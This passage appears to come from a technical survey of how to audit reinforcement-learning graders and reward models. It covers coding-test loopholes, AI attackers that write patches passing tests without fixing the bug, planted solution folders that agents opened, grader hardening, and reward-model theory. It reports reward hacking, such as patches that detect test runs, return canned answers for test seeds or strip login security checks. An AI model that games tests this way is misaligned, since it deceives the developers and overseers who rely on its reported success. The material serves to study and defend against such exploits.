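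After re-scoring the rollouts of the invented coding pipeline, the overseer needs trusted checks only on rollouts where the two grader versions disagree, since exactly one version is right about each. If they disagree on 2,000 rollouts, checking a random 200 costs $400 and shows which version is right more often. These checks do not reveal errors that both versions make.

Re-scoring works only if the verdict depends entirely on what the developer stored. Some graders also read the state of the session, such as a database the agent changed, and that state may be gone once the run ends. The new rewards would then be wrong, without any error message. NVIDIA has each grader declare whether re-scoring is safe and treats graders without a declaration as unsafe. The software refuses to re-score with unsafe graders unless the user overrides it, in which case it marks the output file as unsafe.

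Stored rollouts are also limited because they show only what a policy did under the old grader. If the new grader has a loophole that none of them used, re-scoring them won't reveal it.

### Reference solutions and altered copies of them

The easiest known answer to obtain is the task's reference solution, which should pass the task's tests. Liu and colleagues ran the tests for their 21,099 coding tasks and found that the reference patch failed in 1,652 of them. Identifying these tasks as broken requires no judgement.

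A grader can accept the reference patch and reject the original code, yet still reward a wrong patch. One test called a function that inverts an image but didn't check its output, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. The reference patch also passed, and the original code failed because it crashed.

A stronger test alters the reference in ways that have a known effect on the verdict. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used this method on the grader for a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference sequence. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, uses an AI judge for the wording of messages, and checks order and timing. The researchers made some changes that should leave the reference correct,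 such as swapping two independent actions, and others that should make it wrong, such as replying to the wrong email. They then confirmed that the grader's verdicts matched these expectations.

Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only the mistakes their designers thought of, and that altered references may not resemble what a real agent does. For this reason, they also labeled 450 real trajectories by hand.

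| Grader | Agreement with the hand labels | Accepted trajectories that were correct | Correct trajectories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's grader | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| An AI judge given all the criteria in one prompt | 72% | 53% | 83% |

A grader that performs well on ordinary trajectories may still fail during training. When the team used an early version of the grader as a reward, the policy learned to fill its answers with complex code that gave the user no information, and the AI judge accepted them. Adding a check on writing style stopped this.

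Testing graders on altered reference outputs can also reveal faults that attacks miss. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan tested the graders for 40 tasks that produce scientific outputs, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A program damaged the reference outputs in 780 ways, including scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows and deleting values. The graders for 35 tasks rejected everything that was clearly wrong, but the other five accepted some damaged outputs. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to results with missing locations.

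Rajan also had AI models attack these graders. Single attempts broke none of the five, and an agent given up to an hour per task broke none of the graders on the four tasks it finished. An attacker usually looks for a shortcut to a passing answer, whereas the damaged outputs show how far from correct an answer can be before the grader rejects it. Fixing a grader sometimes requires expert knowledge. One grader accepted a map with every value multiplied by 1.34, and only a specialist can say how much error the method should be allowed.

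### Correct work that a grader rejects

To find wrong rejections, the overseer needs correct work that differs from the reference solution as well as the reference solution itself, because developers often build the tests around the reference. Liu and colleagues had an AI agent write such patches and run the tests on them. On 3,143 of the 17,861 tasks that had passed the standard gate (17.6%), the agent concluded that the tests were too strict. One of these tasks was to add a missing option to a program's help text. A patch that did this scored zero because the test also required a function to return the text instead of printing it.

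OpenAI found the same fault in widely used benchmarks. According to Rajan, the company's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that the tests rejected correct solutions on at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, since tests that reject correct answers can make a task look hard, as the SWE-Gym audit suggested. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would no longer use the benchmark. Its later audit of the newer SWE-bench Pro estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

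Writing new correct solutions takes work, but the base model may already have produced some. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, studied a program that checks an agent's actions against a written security policy, such as a rule against paying anyone the user has not named. Yu recommends replaying the base model's successful rollouts through the program before training and looking for actions that the user requested but the program refuses.

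The program flagged 71 of 570 successful training rollouts as violations. In 26 of those 71, it had rejected the action the user wanted. Each rejection includes the rule that caused it, so a developer can find the faulty rule quickly. Replaying the rollouts takes almost no compute because they already exist.

Yu trained a model with the faulty rules anyway. The program refused every successful payment in the banking tasks used for training, so the model never saw an approved one. On new tasks, the trained model made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 trajectories, down from 24.4 before training. The aim was to teach it which payments were forbidden, but it had apparently learned to avoid the payment tool.

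This test needs a separate signal of success, which in Yu's case came from the benchmark. It also can't show whether the grader would wrongly reject something the base model never tried.

### Searching for wrong answers that pass

An overseer can have an AI model search for exploitable errors. Rajan did this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He gave the model the description of the bug, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and told it not to copy the patch. The model proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan ran those in which it expressed confidence.

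With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 tasks. But a passing patch isn't necessarily wrong, so Rajan compared each one with the reference in two stages.

1. A program compared the text of the two patches, ignoring spacing and comments. Five were copies of the reference, and three tasks had no other passing patches.
2. For the remaining 20 patches, an AI model wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. The script ran on the reference and on each patch. Two patches gave the same results as the reference on every input, and 18 gave different results on at least one.

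Those 18 patches covered 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. Without the comparison, the rate would have been 28.6%. Many of the patches worked only for the exact names or values in the tests, and one checked whether a test was running and changed its behavior if it was.

A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more. The table shows this attacker's averages over three runs. The last column counts only tasks where the patch and the reference differed on a case mentioned in the bug description.

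| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the reference | Difference on a case in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A weak attacker can miss a loophole that a stronger model would find, so a low rate is only a lower bound. Repeating the attack can also break more tasks. Each of the three Sonnet 5.5 runs broke 28 or 29 tasks, but together they broke 35. An overseer should use an attacker at least as capable as the policy, run it several times, and report which model it was.

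When the attacker could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct fix. If a fix is short, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to solve the problem. Rajan adds that the model may have memorized fixes from this well-known benchmark. Either way, counting every passing patch as an exploit would overstate how often the tests accept incorrect patches.

A patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid solution, so the last column of the table is a safer guide to how many patches are wrong. A person who read the Sonnet 4 patches found one that was clearly a hack in only 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). The comparison script can also miss a difference. The tasks were the first 50 in the dataset, minus one whose reference failed, and came from only two of its 12 software projects, so the rates may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

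The audit was cheap. The Sonnet 4 attack cost $1.43 in model fees, the later attacks cost $10.18, and the comparison scripts cost $4.18. Running the tests also took a few hours. The stronger attacker cost about 30 cents per task, so attacking 1,000 tasks from the coding pipeline would cost roughly $300, excluding test runs.

### What models do with a loose test

An attack shows that a test has a loophole, but ordinary models may never use it. To see whether loopholes affect benchmark scores, Rajan compared the results of 134 public submissions. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could break than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because some tasks are easier to pass, whether honestly or not. When Rajan compared the breakable tasks only with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the breakable ones still had higher scores,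 but the difference was modest and clear only when all three runs were combined.

Newer benchmarks also have loopholes. After engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro, single attacks with Sonnet 5.5 still broke 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, they broke 9 of 112. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to DeepSWE and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. The wrong patches came from tasks that nobody had repaired or excluded, so the earlier attacks had apparently missed the loopholes in those tasks.

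The estimate depends heavily on what counts as wrong. TestJack, a separate auditing system, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. It writes extra tests, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and rejects any patch that fails one. Rajan counted an attempt as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three AI reviews agreed, and calls the result a lower bound. TestJack's figure may include valid solutions that differ from the reference, but the two audits also used different models and attempts.

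Researchers can also measure how often models exploit a grader by planting a loophole and monitoring its use. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the solution and the tests to 89 computer-terminal tasks, with a note asking agents not to explore it. Software recorded every access. With no further warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. Every recorded access is real, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behavior. Roth and colleagues note that the software can't detect exploits they didn't plant, so the true rates could be higher.

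### Wrong fixes in released training data

The same comparison can be used on data that developers have already trained on. SWE-smith released 5,016 trajectories used to train a coding model, all with patches that had passed the tests. Rajan recovered 3,973 of the patches, of which 280 matched the reference and 3,693 differed from it. Rajan then took one differing patch per task from 12 software projects and obtained a usable comparison for 873 of these patches.

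| Result | Patches | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on a case in the task description | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by one AI review | 60 | 6.9% |

The drop from 60.7% to 6.9% shows that a difference in behavior does not prove a mistake. The review classified 91 of the 169 patches as harmless because they differed only in details such as formatting or the order of results, and it was inconclusive on another 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained model's patch followed the description more closely than the reference did, so the reference itself was questionable.

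A second AI model reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches that the first review had marked wrong, and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only patches that both reviews marked wrong, and 10.5% counting patches that either review marked wrong. No person labeled any of the cases, and the models all came from one family, so they could make the same mistakes.

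Some of the wrong patches were clearly written just to pass the tests. One checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login system. Training on such patches teaches a model to write more of them, even though every example passed the filter.

Rajan found wrong fixes in 5.4% of the patches compared from a second dataset, R2E-Gym, and in 2.3% from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The methods differed somewhat, so the lower rate does not prove that NVIDIA's data is better. The comparison scripts for SWE-smith cost $45.88, or about 5 cents per patch. In the coding pipeline, an overseer could use such scripts to choose which demonstrations get a trusted check, as long as some of the others also get one.

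### Repairing a loose test

When a grader passes incorrect work, a developer can write a new test that rejects that work. AI models can write these tests, but Rajan found that most were faulty. Of 105 new tests that either passed or failed on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behavior. Adding such a test would make the grader reject correct work.

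Rajan also had an AI judge decide whether each new test blocked the exploit it was written for. The judge returned yes 92 times, and running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of those verdicts. Of these, 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the new test failed on the reference, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference and the exploit, so it didn't block the exploit. Discarding tests that failed on the reference reduced the errors, but 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were still wrong.

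The consequences were worse for whole tasks. In one run, the judge marked 7 of 8 loose tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one of those fixes. An earlier version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and reported that 9 of 11 tasks were repaired. *Checking the Checkers* repeats that figure.

Rajan also found two mistakes in the audit's software. A later experiment had overwritten a file, so three of the four repair runs wrote tests against the wrong exploits. A script also applied only the parts of a patch that fit, then ran the tests on the incomplete result. Neither mistake produced an error message. An overseer should make such software stop whenever it can't apply a patch in full, because otherwise the test results may come from partly patched code that nobody wrote.

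The reliable method is to run each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch, since it must pass on the reference and fail on the patch. Using this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data, including many found in a later search. For the other 34, the model never wrote a test that met both conditions.

### Whether stricter tests improve training

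Loose tests matter to a developer only if they make the trained model worse. To test whether they do, Liu and colleagues took the 5,351 tasks on which a wrong patch had earned full reward and had an AI agent strengthen the tests. The agent could add only requirements that followed from the task description or the software's established behavior. The new tests had to accept the reference solution and reject the original faulty code. The agent produced acceptable tests for 4,909 tasks, of which 4,889 were usable for training.

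They then trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on these tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stricter ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with the stricter tests solved 59.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in its first 350 steps.

Training looked less successful with the stricter tests. By step 250, the model trained with them had passed all eight attempts at 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the original tests. Part of that difference probably came from the original tests passing incorrect patches, although the two models also learned different things and so produced different patches. A developer who looked only at progress on the training tasks would have chosen the original tests, which were the worse grader.

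This is the best available evidence that repairing tests improves a model, but most of the paper's comparisons used a single run of each kind, so chance could account for some of the gap. All the tasks originally had loose tests, so a typical collection would probably benefit less. Liu and colleagues did not add a check that the new tests reject a particular wrong patch until after this experiment, and they have run it on only 20 tasks. Some of the stricter tests may therefore reject few wrong patches.

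*Checking the Checkers* reports a preregistered experiment on MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, in which loose tests did almost no harm. They inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrong passes did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests that the policy never learned to exploit the tests. The two results are compatible if the harm depends on whether the policy finds a loophole. Large software projects may have more loopholes than short exercises, but nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

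### Hardening a grader against stronger models

Fixing one loophole often leaves others open, and future models may find exploits that current ones miss. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., October 2026) describes an automatic process that repeatedly attacks and repairs a grader.

1. Software moves the grader into a separate container and copies over only the files it needs to score, so the agent can't tamper with the grader itself.
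2. An attacking model reads the grader's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A judge confirms whether it cheated.
3. A repairing model changes the grader or the list of files that reach it.
4. The process accepts the repair only if it passes three checks. A reviewer must confirm that it does not weaken the tests or change the task, all stored legitimate solutions must still pass, and another model must solve the task afresh from the original instructions.
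5. The attacker then starts again on the repaired grader, for up to 15 rounds.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, for the attacks and repairs on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of work done at a computer terminal. They then tested the result with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original grader | Separate container only | After the full process |
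|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Successful attacks, grader's code hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful attacks, grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader into its own container blocked more than half of the attacks when the attacker could not see the code. It did little when the attacker could see the code, because they could still write outputs designed to satisfy a weak check. Repeated repair helped more in that case. When the researchers collected attacks and then made a single repair, under the same acceptance checks, 83.3% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker could see the code.

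The acceptance checks prevented many wrong rejections. Without them, attacks with visible code succeeded slightly less often (57.5%), but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. On one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have excluded a file that a legitimate solution needed. A fresh attempt at the task exposed the problem, and the repairing model corrected it.

Even after 15 rounds, an attacker who could read the code succeeded in most attempts. A policy in training usually can't read the grader, but it makes thousands of attempts and learns from every reward, so its rate of wrong passes could be well above the 12.1% in the table. Zeng and colleagues leave training a policy on the repaired graders to future work.

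## Judging learned reward models without training a policy

An attacker can read a program-based grader's code and look for a way around its rules, but a reward model has no written rules to read. The most direct way to find out what a policy would learn from a reward model is to train a policy on it, but each run can take hundreds of chip-hours even for a small model. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements of the reward model itself that predict the result of training.

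### From preferences to scores

Developers usually start with pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or an AI model has chosen the better one. They then fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the formula gives the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

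A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

This loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected response pulls ahead. It depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change it.

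The obvious test is to hold back some of the preference pairs and count how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

RewardBench 2 is a standard set of such tests, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. It is still in use, and *RM-OPD* (2026) includes it among eight public test suites for reward models and AI judges.

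Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses that a fixed language model had written to questions from seven other tests. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy's average test score before training was 54.1.

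| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Score choosing the best of 16 | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

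Over all 17 runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's final score is about +0.7. Without the three deliberately spoiled reward models, it is about −0.7, because the three remaining reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues chose these runs to include mismatches, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. But the benchmark was evidently much better at identifying broken reward models than at ranking working ones. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model related to the policy, instead of using the high-scoring reward model directly.

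In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak connection in a larger experiment. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model in place of human judgement, so these figures include some of that model's errors.

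Two reward models with similar accuracy can have opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes two AI judges with comparable results on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving on other tests, while a policy trained with the other collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, and this weakness mattered more than the model's benchmark score. Response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

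Benchmarks designed for a particular use may better predict how reward models perform in that use, but the evidence is limited. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the quality of responses that reward models selected, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison used only nine reward models, too few to show that the two correlations differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly than those of other benchmarks with performance in both response selection and PPO training.

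### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scored higher, but the size of the difference also affects what a policy learns. The invented example below has one prompt and three possible outputs, and each of the last three columns shows a different reward model.

| Output | Share of the policy's answers | True reward | Flat | Sharp | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
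| A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.99% | 0 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly. The sharp model gets one of the three wrong, because it puts C above B. In the simplest kind of policy, each output has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$ that determines how likely it is. Under plain policy-gradient training, this number changes at the rate

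$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. With the true reward, the gap between A's number and B's grows at a rate of 0.5. With the flat model it grows at 0.005, so the policy learns to prefer A 100 times more slowly. With the less accurate sharp model it grows at 1, twice as fast as with the true reward.

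Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. The *reward variance* is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own outputs. The time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

This holds however accurate the reward model is, and for both the model's reward and the true reward. In the example, the reward variance is 0.25 for the true reward and about 0.0004 for the flat model, so the theorem's minimum time is about eight times longer for the flat model. The theorem gives only a lower limit, and the actual slowdown is much larger.

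Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the scores of the true reward while keeping its rankings. The sixth was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with a simple average of variance and accuracy. Six reward models are too few to trust the exact figures. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because the true reward can start to fall when a policy trains for too long on an inaccurate reward model.

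An overseer can measure reward variance without trusted checks by sampling a few responses per prompt from the starting policy, scoring them, and calculating the spread after putting all the reward models on the same scale. The result applies only to that policy, since another policy may rarely produce the outputs that a reward model separates well. The effect of variance also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which would largely remove the slowdown in the example but would also magnify any noise in the flat model's scores.

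Shang and colleagues explain why the sharp model's mistake can help. If a mediocre output is common and the best one is rare, training first moves the policy towards the mediocre output, and the policy can stay there for a very long time. Scoring the mediocre output too low prevents this. They adjusted the accuracy test so that it doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when the rejected responses all score below the policy's average, since training moves the policy away from such responses anyway. The adjusted test usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation was still below 0.4.

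### Small errors that training magnifies

The blind-spot model scores A and B perfectly but scores the bad output C far too high. It still looks excellent on data collected from the starting policy, because C appears only once in 10,000 outputs. The mean squared error on that data is only 0.0016, and the model ranks more than 99.9% of random pairs correctly.

Training then changes how often C appears. Developers commonly maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which is zero for identical policies and grows as they separate. The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\beta = 5$, training on the blind-spot model raises C's share from 0.01% to 81% and lowers the policy's true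 average reward from 0.5 to −0.63. Training on the true reward would have raised that average to 0.99.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a limit on this kind of loss, which they call *regret*:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{coverage factor} \times \text{error on the labelled data}$$

Here the error is the variance of the difference between the true reward and the reward model's score. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the labelled data, across policies trained on the reward model, the true reward, or any mixture of the two. In the example, the error is 0.0016 and the coverage factor is about 8,100, so the limit on regret is about 33. The actual regret, including the penalty term, is 2.9. A small error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret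 if training can make an output thousands of times more common.

A better training method cannot remove the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, considered every method that picks a response using only the starting policy and an imperfect reward model. For each one there is a case in which it loses at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

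compared with a better policy. Coverage here measures how rare that better policy's responses are under the starting policy. With a coverage of 10,000 and an error of 0.0016, the loss is 1, as large as the difference between A and B. Avoiding rare outputs altogether doesn't help, because a rare output with a high score may really be the best one. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) likewise proves that keeping the policy close to its starting point is not enough to prevent this kind of failure.

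An overseer can reduce the danger by choosing different outputs to label. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, which draws outputs from a policy already optimized against the reward model and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. They compare it with sampling from the starting policy, using a simple model where each label corrects one output's score. Suppose 100 bad outputs share 1% of the starting policy's probability, and the reward model overrates all of them. Labeling about 1,500 outputs drawn by envelope sampling would find every bad output with 95% probability. Labeling 7,100 outputs from the starting policy would probably still leave enough bad outputs for strong optimization to find them.

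In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting an AI judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's scores, which the researchers acknowledge is usually impossible to verify. It also needs an optimized policy to sample from, so the overseer must train one or find a substitute.

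### Measuring the distance between reward functions

An overseer with a trusted reward function could compare the learned one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because two functions can assign very different rewards and still favor the same behavior. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Potential shaping* also leaves it unchanged. This method assigns a value $\Phi(s)$ to every state $s$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Over a long sequence of moves, the additions cancel except for a term for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

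Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward function $R$ to a *canonical form* that is the same for all shaped versions of the function:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(m(s') - \bar m\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ by a random action to a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The overseer chooses the distributions of the random states and actions. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms over a sample of moves. The distance is

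$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

A simple example has two states, 0 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and rewards that don't depend on the action. $R_1$ gives a reward of 1 for every move that ends in state 1. $R_2$ is $R_1$ plus shaping, with $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(1)=4$.

| Move | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
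| 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For the move from 0 to 1 under $R_2$, the average reward is −2.5 for moves from state 1, 1.5 for moves from state 0, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward is therefore

$$3 + 0.5(-2.5) - 1.5 - 0.5(-0.5) = 0.5$$

The raw columns have a correlation of 0.6, which would give a distance of 0.45. The canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. A third function that gives a reward of 1 only for moving from 0 to 1 does reward different behavior, and its EPIC distance from $R_1$ is 0.53.

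Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the loss from using the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. The limit is proportional to the distance between the two rewards and to a constant $K$, which grows if those policies make moves that are rare in the overseer's sample. It applies even in environments where the same actions have different effects.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this limit can be large compared with the whole range of returns a policy could earn. STARC distances also remove differences that average out over the possible next states, and they rescale the rewards before comparing them. When a policy change raises the return under the learned reward, a small STARC distance limits how much true return can be lost, as a share of that range, while a large distance guarantees that some such change lowers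 the true return. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with actual regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

These guarantees are hard to use when the overseer can only sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matched the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. On moves by a random agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 for a learned reward that trained policies well, yet policies trained on Mirage failed badly. The problem showed up only on a mixture of random and expert moves, where the distance rose to 0.397. Estimation noise can also distort the result. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, though the estimates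 still ranked the different functions in the expected order.

Both methods are harder to apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no sample covers them evenly and $K$ can be enormous. The canonical form also pairs states at random, which for text means moving from one passage to an unrelated one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Most tasks also have no trusted reward function to compare with, only a limited number of trusted checks.

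A simpler version is still practical because most reward models score a finished response once, so there is no shaping between steps to remove. The overseer can subtract each prompt's average from both the reward model's scores and the trusted scores, then calculate the correlation between them. This uses more information than accuracy does, but both describe only the responses in the sample.

### Best-of-n selection as a substitute for training

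In *best-of-n selection*, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This applies some of the optimization pressure of training without changing any weights. An overseer can run trusted checks on the selected responses to see whether their true quality rises with $n$.

A short calculation gives the amount of pressure. Let $u$ be a response's rank among the policy's possible responses, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. Selection makes a response of rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

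$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is about 1.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula is exact if no two responses have the same score, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound in general. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so matching a policy that training has moved by 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses per prompt.

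*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared selection and training under controlled conditions. A large "gold" reward model played the part of human judges and labelled the data for smaller reward models. As optimization against a smaller model increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was

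$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the penalty setting above). The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.5, the true score would peak at a divergence of 7.4 nats and return to its starting level at 55.

Reinforcement learning took more divergence than selection to produce the same gain or loss, but the small model's score and the gold score were related in a similar way under both methods. This similarity is the main evidence for using selection as a substitute for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

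More recent results show that best-of-n selection can be a poor substitute for training a policy. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect a flat reward model, which gives different responses nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for best-of-n, although it may train a policy very slowly. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the three reward models built on a different base model were the best of the 17 at choosing responses but among the worst for training.

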